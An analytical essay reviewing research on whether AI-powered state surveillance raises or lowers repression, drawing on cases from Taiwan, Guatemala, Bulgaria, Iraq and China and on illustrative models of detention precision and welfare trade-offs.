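# Does AI-powered surveillance increase state repression or substitute for it?

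## What the question asks and how repression is measured

In AI-powered surveillance, a state collects data about people through cameras, identity checks, phones and internet monitoring, then uses software to recognise faces, sort people into categories or interpret what they write. Political scientists and economists disagree about how governments use their coercive power once they have these tools. Some expect less repression, since police who know who the opponents are can leave everyone else alone. Others expect more, because the tools make it much easier to find opponents, which used to be the hard part of repression.

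Whether surveillance appears to replace repression or increase it can depend on the area and period over which detentions are counted. Suppose three people in a district of five thousand are organising a protest. One government cannot find them, so its police seal the district and detain six hundred residents for a week. Another government matches phone records to camera footage, finds the three and arrests them the evening before the protest. This takes so little effort that it can do the same the next week over a petition or a reading group, which the first government would have let pass. The second government therefore detains fewer people in that district that week, but its national total for the year could be higher or lower than the first government's.

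### Repression, surveillance and analysis

Repression is state action, or the threat of it, that makes it harder or riskier to oppose the government, from police visits and travel bans to imprisonment and killing. In *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* (2016), deMeritt notes that states also use coercion to deter murder, and that coercion becomes repressive when it violates freedoms such as speech and assembly, breaks due process or threatens people's physical safety. Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), list unlawful surveillance itself as a form of repression. That definition is defensible, but under it any increase in unlawful surveillance counts as an increase in repression. The question can be investigated only if surveillance is kept separate from what the state does to people as a result.

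Selective repression targets individuals for what they have done or seem likely to do, while indiscriminate repression falls on people because of the group or place they belong to. Preventive repression stops opposition before it becomes public, while reactive repression responds to a protest or rebellion already under way. Surveillance is a substitute for repression if increasing surveillance reduces repression, and a complement if it increases repression.

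Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, separate gathering information, analysing it and influencing behaviour. A camera whose footage nobody watches only gathers information. From here on, "digital surveillance" means the gathering, with or without AI, and "AI analysis" means the second step, in which software does identification, sorting and interpretation that otherwise needs human watchers. A study of a police database is therefore evidence about digital surveillance, and only indirectly about AI. Besides face recognition, AI analysis includes classifying texts by topic, picking out the names of people and organisations in them, and mapping who is in contact with whom. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), these three techniques are already components of state surveillance systems. States watched people long before these tools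 existed, but AI changes the cost and labour of doing so at scale, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026).

### The ruler's information problem

A government with a large police force may still not know who its opponents are, because people who fear punishment hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification. The more subjects fear a ruler, the less the ruler learns about what they think, a problem Ronald Wintrobe named the dictator's dilemma in 1998. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting the crowd's support. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days. Fear also affects surveys. Over 90 percent of Chinese respondents say they approve of the Communist Party when interviewers ask them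 directly, but the experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* indicate that some of this stated approval comes from fear.

Under the updating rule in Gehlbach and colleagues' model, a ruler learns less from cheering crowds when repression is harsher. Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular before any crowd gathers, and popular rulers always draw cheers. If an unpopular ruler in a mild regime draws cheers one time in ten, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 87 percent. If fear in a harsh regime produces cheers for an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, the same cheering raises the chance to only 43 percent. The ruler must then decide whether to send out the security forces without knowing if there is a threat. Harsh rulers are not necessarily less secure, though, because a big security apparatus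 also makes it easier to send the forces out. Gehlbach and colleagues treat these as two opposing effects.

Ceaușescu did not know how many Romanians had turned against his regime. For arrests, it matters more to know who the opponents are. An honest anonymous poll could show a ruler that 30 percent of a city is hostile without identifying any of them. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu builds a theory on this second problem and argues that digital surveillance solves it, because people's messages, searches and movements reveal things they would never tell an official. Xu partly concedes the obvious objection that people will start falsifying their views in messages too once they learn that the state reads them, but answers that governments have a reason to keep their repression quiet so that people go on talking. If Xu is right, this secrecy makes repression harder to measure.

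### Five claims that share one name

The statement that surveillance "substitutes for repression" can mean at least five different things, and writers often shift from one meaning to another.

1. Surveillance replaces violence: states that watch more kill, beat and torture less.
2. Selective repression replaces indiscriminate repression: police arrest the three organisers and leave the neighbourhood alone.
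3. Preventive repression replaces reactive repression: the arrest comes before the march, so nobody has to break up the march.
4. Repression replaces co-optation, meaning the buying of acquiescence with welfare, public services or jobs.
5. Machines replace police labour: software does what informers and desk officers used to do.

The fourth claim causes the most confusion because it contains the word "replaces" but predicts *more* repression. In Xu's theory, a government that cannot tell committed opponents from mild ones spends money on welfare for everybody, hoping to keep the mild ones from protesting. Once it can identify the committed ones, arresting them is cheaper, so arrests go up and welfare goes down. Surveillance therefore complements repression, which substitutes for welfare.

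The fifth claim is about who does the work and leaves open how much gets done. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, cite an estimate that East Germany's Stasi had one spy for every 66 citizens, and argue that a modern dictatorship no longer needs such manpower. They also report that dictatorships relying more on digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance, use more torture and imprisonment. They therefore accept the fifth claim and reject the first. The two positions are compatible because a state can either dismiss the officers whom software frees from reading files or send them to more people's homes.

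Other features of repression can also vary independently. A state could stop sweeping neighbourhoods but torture the few people it does arrest, which would make the second claim true and the first false. A curfew over a whole city on the eve of an anniversary is both preventive and indiscriminate. Selective repression can also be extensive. A government that replaces five sweeps a year of six hundred people each with four thousand individual arrests has become more selective and more repressive. Selective repression can also be inaccurate, since police can work through a list name by name even if most of the people on it never planned anything. The list's precision is the share of people on it who really belong to the group being sought, which is separate from whether the state targets individuals or neighbourhoods.

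### What the usual measures record

Researchers can observe only part of the repression that occurs, and which part depends on how the state and its opponents behave. When police break up a demonstration, both the dissent and the repression are visible. When police arrest the organisers beforehand, only the repression is visible, and only if someone reports it. Ritter and Conrad point out that when people stay home because they expect to suffer for protesting, there is neither dissent nor repression to observe, even though the government would have readily repressed a protest.

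Lists of political prisoners are the most direct measure, since each entry is a person whom the state locked up. Xu uses a US congressional commission's database on China, which after cleaning holds 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, or about one and a half for each of roughly 2,860 counties over twelve years. The list misses prisoners whose families and friends never contacted a human rights group, and those whom courts convicted of invented non-political crimes. It also misses repression short of detention, such as police visits, cancelled train tickets and calls to employers. Comparing each county with its own past removes some of the distortion, because under-reporting that stays constant within a county cancels out. This comparison does not help if surveillance itself changes how often arrests come to light.

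States can hide even killings for years or decades. Brazil's military regime buried victims in clandestine graves or threw them into the ocean, and the full extent became public only when a truth commission reported in 2014. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) compares the commission's yearly counts of political killings with the share of submitted books that the regime openly censored. Between 1964 and 1979 the two tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.45. The evidence is thin, because there are only sixteen yearly observations and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Still, an observer in those years who judged the regime by its censorship would have tended to think it milder when it was killing more. Even complete counts of killings are a limited measure of repression, because a state can imprison thousands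 without killing anyone.

Governments publish security budgets even for places where no activist keeps a list of repressive acts. Xu's figures cover county spending on police, prosecutors and courts, but leave out the army, the paramilitary police and most of the cost of the surveillance system. They measure the state's capacity for repression more than its use, and they include money for ordinary policing, such as catching burglars. The measure is weakest if the fifth claim is true and machines replace police labour, because a budget could then fall while arrests rise.

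Protest counts are the measure most likely to mislead, because a fall in protest does not necessarily mean a fall in repression. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities saw signs of a planned opposition march, sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds. A dataset of protests would include only the second episode. Foreign governments also reacted more strongly to the second. The United States expressed concern in 2011 but imposed sanctions over the 2018 shootings.

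They address this by looking at whether anyone foresaw a protest. A government focused on prevention blocks the protests it can foresee, so the ones that still happen are surprises. They therefore score a country as more preventive in months when a risk-management firm's security alerts flagged no protest in advance. They acknowledge that a quiet month gets the same score whether people are contented or terrified, but respond that their main finding, that governments with more money prevent more, still holds when they exclude countries where protest is especially rare.

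Expert ratings can in principle capture fear and harassment that leave no record, which event counts cannot. But they depend on what experts can find out. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, used 136 analysts and about 45 advisers to cover the whole world in 2025. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which prefers raters inside the country, has no ratings for Russia or Iran. Experts' standards also shift, so the same conduct may earn a worse score in 2020 than in 1990.

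Titova and colleagues try to correct the two most serious faults, concealment and deterrence, with a single index. It equals one minus the probability that activists organise, plus the probability that the state represses them, openly or in secret. In a hypothetical country of 100 towns, activists organise in 80 and the state represses them in 40, so the index is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. After a few years of intimidation, they organise in only 20 towns and the state represses them in 15. Acts of repression have fallen by more than half, but the index has risen to 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95.

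This is a very useful way to think about intimidation, but as a measurement it relies on a strong assumption, that activists would organise everywhere if they had nothing to fear. It therefore counts people who stay home because they are satisfied as people the state has silenced. Titova and colleagues estimate the index for Russia from 2020 to 2025 and find it close to its maximum throughout, even in the earlier years when recorded repression was lower. This finding is weaker evidence than it first appears, because their estimate stays near one when opinion changes slowly. It starts at one and subtracts a term that depends on how far approval of the opposition drops from one month to the next, according to a pollster with ties to the Russian state. For example, if approval slips from 30 to 28 percent in a month with repressive events on half the days, the index is 0.99.

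### Difference-in-differences

Several of the studies that try to isolate the effect of surveillance use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that received a measure with the change in places that did not. Suppose counties with new cameras go from an average of 4 political arrests a year to 9, while counties without them go from 3 to 6. The raw increase of 5 overstates the cameras' effect, because arrests were rising everywhere. Subtracting the other counties' increase of 3 leaves an estimated effect of 2 arrests per county. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cameras, an assumption known as parallel trends. The assumption fails if, for example, police put cameras where they already expected trouble to grow. The estimate also covers only recorded arrests, so it would not show whether the cameras frightened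 people out of organising or whether the police became better at keeping detentions quiet.

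## Why better information could reduce repression

The main argument for treating surveillance as a substitute for repression is older than digital technology. Governments punish people indiscriminately largely because they cannot tell who their opponents are. This gives innocent people little reason to obey, makes new enemies and damages the economy. If surveillance can identify opponents, a government does better to arrest a few of them than to round up a whole neighbourhood, and the police can leave most residents alone.

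### Why punishing the innocent tends to fail

Much of the reasoning comes from research on civil wars, in which armies often cannot distinguish their enemies from civilians. *The Logic of Violence* (Kalyvas 2006) shows that even indiscriminate violence usually has a purpose. In March 1944, for example, the German occupiers of Greece announced that they would hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage, unless someone caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could show they had actively discouraged sabotage. The Germans wanted to frighten villagers into informing on the partisans.

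A threat like this deters people only if obeying makes them safer. If soldiers hang whoever they find, a villager who avoids the partisans runs about the same risk as one who feeds them. Obeying can even be more dangerous. One Greek villager recalled a German night raid that caught only men with no ties to the partisans, because those with ties slept outside the village. Partisans could also offer protection, and each killing gave relatives a motive for revenge. German observers in Yugoslavia concluded that reprisals were driving politically indifferent Serbs to join the resistance.

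Selective violence avoids this problem, since people who stay out of the conflict can expect to stay safe. But it works only if they believe this. Kalyvas points out that an army can target individuals more or less at random and still deter people, as long as the public thinks it had reasons for choosing them. Some mistakes don't weaken deterrence if the army has local agents, avoids blatant errors and keeps its sources secret. A reputation for accurate targeting may therefore matter more to a ruler than how accurate the targeting is.

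Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture, because nobody has made controlled comparisons of what happens with and without such violence. In some cases it has clearly worked. In October 1941 German troops shot all 207 men in two villages in northern Greece after partisans had killed German soldiers. Neighbouring villages responded by posting guards to keep the partisans out, and some handed partisans over to the Germans. The partisans were too weak at the time to protect anyone. By 1943 they were much stronger, and reprisals no longer had this effect.

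This seriously limits how well the argument applies to a dictatorship at peace, where people usually have no armed rival to run to. Kalyvas accepts that random terror may work for a dictator there. In Argentina, armed leftists tried to provoke the army into a campaign of terror, hoping that popular anger would start a revolution. The army did terrorise the population, but it also eliminated the leftists, so angry people had nobody to join.

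In such countries, the argument depends more on the other ways repression can hurt a government. Xu lists several from earlier studies: large-scale indiscriminate repression lowers economic productivity, can bring foreign sanctions, may split the ruling elite and can provoke mass protest. Xu assumes these effects and does not test them. They seem plausible, but their size must vary a lot. A government that relies on oil exports for revenue, for example, presumably has less to fear from workers missing their shifts.

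### Why rulers do it anyway

Kalyvas considers several explanations for why indiscriminate violence is so common if it works so badly, including ignorance and poor military organisation, but gives most weight to missing information and the difficulty of obtaining it. Finding enemies one at a time takes a large organisation with local contacts, whereas shelling a village takes only artillery. In one Vietnamese province with a budget of $300 for gathering intelligence, an American adviser remarked that his side had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells in a month at targets nobody had observed.

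Armies that stay in a conflict for a long time tend to become more selective in whom they target. After German troops killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers in December 1943, their commanders ordered them to look for the actual perpetrators before resorting to reprisals. Troops never fully followed these orders, but by the summer of 1944 the Germans had a growing force of Greek auxiliaries who knew which families had sons with the partisans. Selective violence was not always small in scale or accurate. By one estimate, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years. Kalyvas also finds that false denunciations are common because people use them to settle private quarrels.

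Frantz and colleagues extend the argument to digital surveillance, which they think lets a dictatorship achieve the same results as older repression without the collateral damage. Phone records and camera footage do not depend on a neighbour's willingness to talk, so they might supply the missing information even where few people will help the police.

### An illustrative city

As an invented example, suppose that a city of 1,000,000 people contains 1,000 organisers of a protest movement, and that the government must detain 500 of them to stop it. The total number of people it has to detain is 500 divided by its precision, the share of detainees who really are organisers, so doubling its precision would halve that number.

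| Precision | People detained | Non-organisers detained | Risk for each non-organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (pure chance) | 500,000 | 499,500 | 50% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 5% |
| 25% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.15% |

An organiser faces a 50 percent risk of detention in every row. If the police choose at random, everybody else faces the same risk, so staying out of politics doesn't make anyone safer. At 1 percent precision, the police do ten times better than chance but still detain one resident in twenty, enough to disrupt workplaces across the city. Raising precision from 1 to 25 percent cuts detentions by 96 percent, even though three out of four detainees are still not organisers. A fairly inaccurate system can therefore spare many people from detention if it replaces a much less accurate one.

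This result assumes that the set of people the regime wants to punish stays fixed. In this example, the government wants to detain 500 organisers of one movement and stops when it has them. Nothing in the arithmetic requires it to stop there, and detentions could rise again if it also began to pursue petitioners and critics it previously could not find.

Even with a fixed set of targets, a government can detain fewer people and keep the same political control. In all three rows it removes the same 500 organisers and the movement ends, so the opposition gains nothing from greater precision. At 25 percent precision the government leaves far fewer angry families, disrupts less work and probably draws less attention from abroad. Residents with no interest in politics do benefit, since their risk of detention falls from one in twenty to about one in 670.

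### Bulgaria and Iraq

Governments that knew more about their citizens have sometimes been less violent, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge was the reason. As Kalyvas argues, people give information to a side that controls their area well enough to protect them. A well-informed government is therefore usually a strong one, and a strong government may need less violence for other reasons.

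In 2014 Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon compared the security services of communist Bulgaria with those of Iraq under Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party. According to Xu, they found that surveillance and targeted repression replaced massive repression in Bulgaria because the secret police could collect more detailed information. The Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*, a summary of talks by the two scholars, suggests that the causes were more complicated. Until the 1960s the Bulgarian secret police recruited informers with rewards and punishments and used their reports to choose targets more precisely, but those targets still faced torture and long prison terms.

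From the 1970s, warnings and reprimands replaced prison sentences. Dimitrov attributes this to Western pressure over human rights, which grew with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement between the Western and communist blocs. Information thus helps explain why Bulgarian repression became more selective, but foreign pressure better explains why it became milder. The government also does not seem to have found that mild methods served it better. Dimitrov considers them ineffective and thinks the regime's shrinking ability to recruit informers and suppress opposition contributed to its collapse.

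Iraq also had an elaborate surveillance system, backed by informers and collaborators, yet Sassoon finds that repression did not decline as the regime matured. To explain this, Sassoon points to the regime's many wars and its lack of a superpower patron to help put down unrest. The regime also sought to destroy even the potential for resistance. A government with that aim does not have a fixed list of 500 organisers, so more precise surveillance need not lead it to detain fewer people.

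*State of Repression* (Blaydes 2018) focuses more on how the regime's control weakened. Swings in the oil price and the war with Iran reduced the regime's capacity to monitor Iraqis, and it often resorted to collective punishment. This deepened divisions between groups and could strengthen the regime's opponents. Ba'thist Iraq is therefore good evidence that indiscriminate repression can backfire in a dictatorship as well as in a civil war. It is weaker evidence about the effect of information, because the same shocks also reduced the regime's capacity to buy support and use force.

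### How secret police are organised

Military rulers in Brazil killed about 18 people a year, while those in neighbouring Argentina killed about 1,280. *Dictators and their Secret Police* (Greitens 2016) traces such differences to the threat that a dictator feared most on taking power. Dictators who fear a coup divide their security forces into competing agencies and recruit from a narrow part of society, so that no rival can turn all of the forces against them. Dictators who fear a popular uprising build a unified service with contacts throughout the population.

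Greitens expects divided security services to be more violent because their officers know less about ordinary people and have social and material incentives to escalate. The Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos had at least five lead agencies and no authority to coordinate them, and violence rose over the course of the dictatorship. Sassoon (2012) notes in *Security Organizations during the Baʿth Era* that the Iraqi regime designed its agencies to overlap.

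Taiwan offers the most detailed evidence because its security apparatus changed from one kind to the other under the same ruler. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government retreated there in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war. Its agencies had developed on the mainland to guard Chiang against rival commanders, and they knew little about Taiwanese society. *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (Greitens 2013), the dissertation behind the book, cites an American diplomatic cable reporting that Taiwan's premier admitted to 15,000 political arrests in 1949 and another 23,000 by August 1950. Together, these came to about one resident in every 200.

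Chiang now saw a popular uprising as the main danger. In the early 1950s his son, Chiang Ching-kuo, unified control of the agencies and extended their intelligence-gathering into local society. The provincial police commissioner counted only 1,345 arrests between January and October 1964. The premier and the commissioner may have counted different things, but records of political trials also show a steep drop in the mid-1950s. Greitens concludes that in unified services "intelligence becomes a substitute for violence".

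The drop is real, but its cause is less certain. In the same years, the ruling party was rebuilding itself and opening branches throughout society. It also redistributed land to reduce discontent and let people vote in local elections. Arrests also began to fall too early for better intelligence to fully explain the drop. The cabinet issued a ruling against illegal arrests in August 1950, and American diplomats saw a significant decline by October, but the reorganisation was not complete until 1955. Greitens treats the ruling as the beginning of the same shift, but an order to obtain warrants can reduce arrests even if the police know no more than before. And if unifying the agencies removed their incentives to escalate, some of the later decline was also unrelated to information.

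The number of security staff is mixed evidence that better information reduces repression. By Greitens's calculations, Taiwan had one security employee for every 132 people and Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one for every 5,090, which fits the argument well. But North Korea, where Greitens sees some of the world's worst human rights abuses, has one for every 124. Taiwan's restraint also coincided with a stronger and better-organised state, and nobody has yet separated the effect of information from the effect of that strength and organisation.

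### An earthquake in Guatemala

Researchers could isolate the effect of information on repression if some police forces lost information for reasons unrelated to politics. Something close to this happened in Guatemala on 4 February 1976, when a magnitude 7.5 earthquake cut roads, electricity and telephone lines across part of the country. Liu and Sullivan (2021), in *And the Heat Goes On*, use the earthquake to test whether police repressed more when they had less information.

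Liu and Sullivan's data come from the archive of the Guatemalan National Police, whose officers never expected outsiders to read it. Investigators discovered the abandoned files in 2006, and a research team went through more than 300,000 of them and recorded over 2,500 repressive acts. Liu and Sullivan use a municipality's position on the fault line to predict its earthquake damage, then relate the predicted damage to whether the police repressed anyone there in a given month. Directly comparing places with good and bad infrastructure could mislead, because governments may build roads and telephone lines where they expect trouble.

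Liu and Sullivan find more repression in the damaged municipalities. They argue that the police could no longer detect movements early, so people had time to organise and the police reacted with force once dissent was in the open. The effect looks modest, however. They describe a ten-fold increase for a municipality with substantially more damage than usual, but their estimates imply an increase of about a tenth. The monthly chance of police repression averages about 3 percent, and one standard deviation of extra damage adds roughly 0.3 percentage points.

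This study comes closer to causal evidence than the other historical studies, but it has several weaknesses. The earthquake damaged the rest of the state as well as its surveillance, and rebuilding gave people new reasons to organise, through cooperatives and disputes over land. Liu and Sullivan adjust for recorded protest and organising, but those records come from the same police whose surveillance the earthquake had disrupted. They also calculate each municipality's recovery from time and distance from the capital instead of observing when surveillance returned. Their data begin in the year of the earthquake, leaving almost no earlier data to check whether places on the fault line already saw more repression. Finally, their measure of repression includes surveillance, so it cannot cleanly show one replacing the other.

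Liu and Sullivan also mention earlier work that found government massacres in Guatemala were less likely where the state was strong. The study's measures of state strength were urban development, literacy and the presence of pro-government militias. All three could be correlated with better information, but none measures it.

The archive's police records from 1975 to 1985, which Sullivan examines in *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (2016), give clearer evidence on why a well-informed government would want to act early. Dissent fell significantly when the police repressed clandestine activities such as meetings, training and fundraising, but escalated when they attacked protests already under way. In *Undermining Resistance* (2016), Sullivan adds that the authorities watched for such activities to anticipate new challengers, and aimed this early repression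 at groups with radical demands.

These results support the idea that information makes preventive and selective repression more effective, but that doesn't mean repression becomes rarer or milder. Sullivan measures how much people protested afterwards. The Guatemalan police tried to reduce protest by arresting, torturing and killing the people they had identified as threats, and from 1980 the government was also massacring whole villages.

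## Why better information could increase repression

The example city had a fixed set of targets, but a real government that can find opponents more easily may go after more of them. It may begin to treat petitioners and critics as threats, or act against people who have only started to complain. It may also cut the welfare spending that used to keep people quiet. In each case the government represses more people than before, though not always more harshly.

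### Cheaper targeting and a wider definition of a threat

In China, according to Xu, a police system alerts local officers when a blacklisted petitioner books a train, bus or plane ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, and the officers go and stop the petitioner. Without the alert, they would have to watch the petitioner's home or every station. Because stopping a petitioner now takes less work, it makes sense to stop those whom the police would once have ignored. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that software can deliver predictive control of whole populations, but even they accept that digital surveillance helps regimes identify opponents and use coercion on a larger scale.

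A government also decides for itself who counts as an opponent, and better information gives it more people to choose from. *Whom to Repress*, a theoretical study of pre-emptive repression, finds that a regime does best to concentrate on the most able dissidents when dissidents' contributions depend on one another moderately, but on the least motivated when they depend on one another very strongly. This is presumably because the least motivated are the easiest to scare off, and everyone else's effort is worth little without them. A regime needs detailed knowledge to identify its least motivated opponents, so better surveillance might lead it to repress people who would hardly call themselves dissidents.

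Suppose the government in the example city also starts to detain people who sign petitions or criticise officials online, so that its target group grows from 1,000 to 25,000. If it still wants to detain half of the group, or 12,500 people, and its precision is still 25 percent, it must make 12,500 / 0.25 = 50,000 detentions. It needed the same number for the 1,000 organisers at 1 percent precision, so the wider definition cancels the entire reduction that came from better precision.

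Reaching 25 percent precision is easier with the larger group, however. Random arrests would catch a member of it 2.5 percent of the time, so the police need to do only ten times better than chance, compared with 250 times better for the 1,000 organisers. Software good enough for the smaller group would probably be more precise with the larger one, which would keep detentions below 50,000. But a government willing to detain 50,000 people could widen its targets this far with much cruder software. The best-known case of a government widening its targets is in Xinjiang, in western China.

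### When greater precision raises detentions

Whether total detentions rise or fall depends on how strongly the government responds to cheaper targeting. Let p be precision, the share of detainees who are real targets, and k the cost of detaining one person, including staff, prison space and any public anger that follows. The police have to detain an average of 1/p people to get one real target, so each real target costs k/p. If k is $1,000, each one costs $100,000 at 1 percent precision and $4,000 at 25 percent.

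Now suppose that the number of successful targetings, T, rises as this price falls:

T = A(p/k)^e

Here A stands for how much the government wants to repress in the first place, and e for its price responsiveness. If e is 0.5, for example, a 1 percent fall in the price leads to about 0.5 percent more successful targetings. Total detentions, D, are then

D = T/p = A · k^(−e) · p^(e−1)

Greater precision lowers this total because the police detain fewer of the wrong people, but raises it because the government pursues more of the right ones. Detentions rise overall only if e is greater than 1. A lower cost per detention has no offsetting effect, so it raises detentions whenever e is above zero.

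The table shows what happens in the example city when precision rises from 1 to 25 percent and k stays the same. At 1 percent precision, the police detain 50,000 people to get 500 real targets.

| Price responsiveness (e) | Successful targetings | Total detentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| 1.5 | 62,500 | 250,000 |

When e is 0, the government has a fixed number of targets, as in the original example, and when e is 1, the result is the same as when the target group grew to 25,000.

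The formula is an illustration, and none of these values of e is a published estimate. In practice e couldn't stay constant forever, because a government eventually runs out of people worth detaining, and k probably rises as prisons fill up and more families become angry. Still, the formula shows that the number of detentions depends on more than the software's accuracy. At an e of 0.5, the 25-fold improvement in precision cuts detentions by 80 percent, but a 25-fold fall in k would bring them back to 50,000. Although k is unlikely to fall that far for detention, it might for travel bans and account closures, which a computer can impose without officers or cells. The milder kinds of repression therefore seem the most likely to increase.

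### Acting before anyone protests

Surveillance data can be used for predictive policing, which, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, lets states repress people for what they might do. Acting earlier usually means acting against more people, because most grievances never become protests. Suppose workers at 100 factories complain about unpaid wages, those at ten of the factories plan a strike, and those at two go through with it. Police who wait have two strikes to break up, while police who read the workers' messages can intervene at ten factories during the planning, or at all 100 when the complaints begin, before they can tell which two will strike.

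Methods used before a protest starts are likely to be milder. Warning the person who runs a factory's chat group does less harm than a baton charge, so repression could affect more people while causing fewer injuries. Whether repression appears to increase would then depend on whether it is measured by the number of people repressed or the number of injuries.

### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu's theory differs from the worked example, which has so far assumed that a badly informed government compensates by detaining people blindly. Xu argues that stable dictatorships seldom use large-scale indiscriminate repression for everyday control. They rely much more on public goods, such as welfare, social stability and economic growth, which make most people reasonably satisfied.

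Xu divides a government's opponents into committed radicals and more numerous, milder moderates, and argues that a successful protest needs both. A government that cannot identify the radicals can therefore still prevent protests by satisfying the moderates with public goods. Public goods will not win over the radicals, who would want far more in return for their support.

Xu gives several reasons why paying the radicals to stay quiet works badly for the government. Imprisoning a radical may cost much less than buying their support. Giving benefits to only some people creates resentment, which can lead to protests. Neither side can trust the other, since the government may stop paying once the danger has passed and the radicals may take the money and protest later.

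As a government gets better at finding radicals, arrests eventually become cheaper than public goods. Suppose a $10 million welfare programme would keep the example city's moderates at home and each detention costs $1,000. Detaining 500 of the 1,000 organisers then costs $50 million if precision (the share of detainees who are organisers) is 1 percent, $10 million if it is 5 percent, and $2 million if it is 25 percent. A government that picks the cheaper option pays for welfare and detains nobody while precision is below 5 percent. At 25 percent, it cancels the welfare programme and detains 2,000 people.

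The same improvement in precision, from 1 to 25 percent, thus either reduces detentions from 50,000 to 2,000 or increases them from zero to 2,000, depending on what the government would have done with poor information. An occupying army that shells villages because it cannot find the partisans may well become less violent when it learns who they are, while a county government that has kept the peace by paying pensions may become more repressive.

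Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that try to deter mass protest and do not depend on large resource rents, such as oil revenue. Governments with plenty of oil money can more easily afford to buy off particular groups. A regime close to collapse may turn to indiscriminate repression as a last resort. Xu considers most of today's dictatorships stable enough for the theory to apply.

The theory takes the arrival of surveillance as given. Xu acknowledges that a government might build a surveillance system because an economic downturn has left it unable to afford welfare, or because it expects an uprising. Welfare cuts and arrests could then follow even if the surveillance made little difference. Xu's data show more political arrests and less public spending in Chinese counties after surveillance systems arrived, but attributing these changes to surveillance requires separating its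 effect from the reasons for adopting it.

It's also not obvious that better information favours arrests over benefits. Some earlier writers expected well-informed autocrats to make more policy concessions, since they would know what people were unhappy about. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) presents a framework in which surveillance makes both repression and co-optation more precise and cheaper. A government could then spend less on welfare and still keep control by directing the money at the people most likely to cause trouble. Karpa and colleagues cite Xu for this part and do not test it, so it adds little independent evidence. But it does identify a gap in Xu's argument. Xu gives more reasons why targeted payments fail with committed radicals than why they would fail with moderates.

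Making opponents easier to target might even increase *indiscriminate* repression. In *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* (*The Journal of Politics*), Jessica Sun models a government with too little money to buy support. Arresting visible opponents deters others by making opposition riskier. Arresting people regardless of their views doesn't have this deterrent effect, but it can improve other people's economic prospects. For example, the government can arrest a businessperson and give that person's land or contracts to somebody else. People with better opportunities have more reason to work and less reason to join the opposition. Under some conditions in the model, the two kinds of repression reinforce each other, so a government that can target opponents more easily does more of both.

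Sun's mechanism depends on arrests creating opportunities for people who remain free. If the arrests damage the economy badly enough, those people end up worse off and the mechanism fails. The model is most plausible where the state controls many of the jobs, contracts and property that arrests make available.

### When the opposition has the same technology

Phones and social media help organisers reach supporters, but they also help the police find organisers. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) analyse both effects using a game-theoretic model of an authoritarian government and an opposition group.

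The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, r, and the opposition chooses how much to put into mobilising people, m. They choose simultaneously, because neither can properly see what the other is doing. More preventive effort raises S(r), the probability that the government stops the opposition before it can organise. More mobilising effort raises G(m), the probability that the opposition, if it is not stopped, brings down the government. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(m). Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and removing the government is worth 1 to the opposition. Each side must supply the resources for its own effort, and better technology, t, reduces the resources that both need for additional effort.

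The government's incentives all favour more prevention. Prevention takes fewer resources, and because the opposition can now organise more easily, the government has more to gain from stopping it early. The opposition's incentives conflict. Organising takes less effort, but the government is more likely to break up the group before it achieves anything, so that effort may be wasted.

Dragu and Lupu work through a simple version in which S(r) = r, G(m) = m, and the costs are r²/2t for the government and m²/2t for the opposition. Each side increases its effort until the cost of a little more would equal the benefit. This gives r = tm for the government and m = t(1 − r) for the opposition. Together, these equations give r = t²/(1 + t²) and m = t/(1 + t²), which produce the following values.

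| Technology (t) | Preventive repression (r) | Opposition effort (m) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |

Preventive repression rises with each row of the table. The danger to the government increases at first, peaks when t is about 0.58, and then falls as the opposition finds it less worthwhile to organise. Preventive repression rises even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government reacts to the greater threat. If the technology helps only the government, as Dragu and Lupu suggest facial recognition may, the opposition makes less effort and the government always becomes safer.

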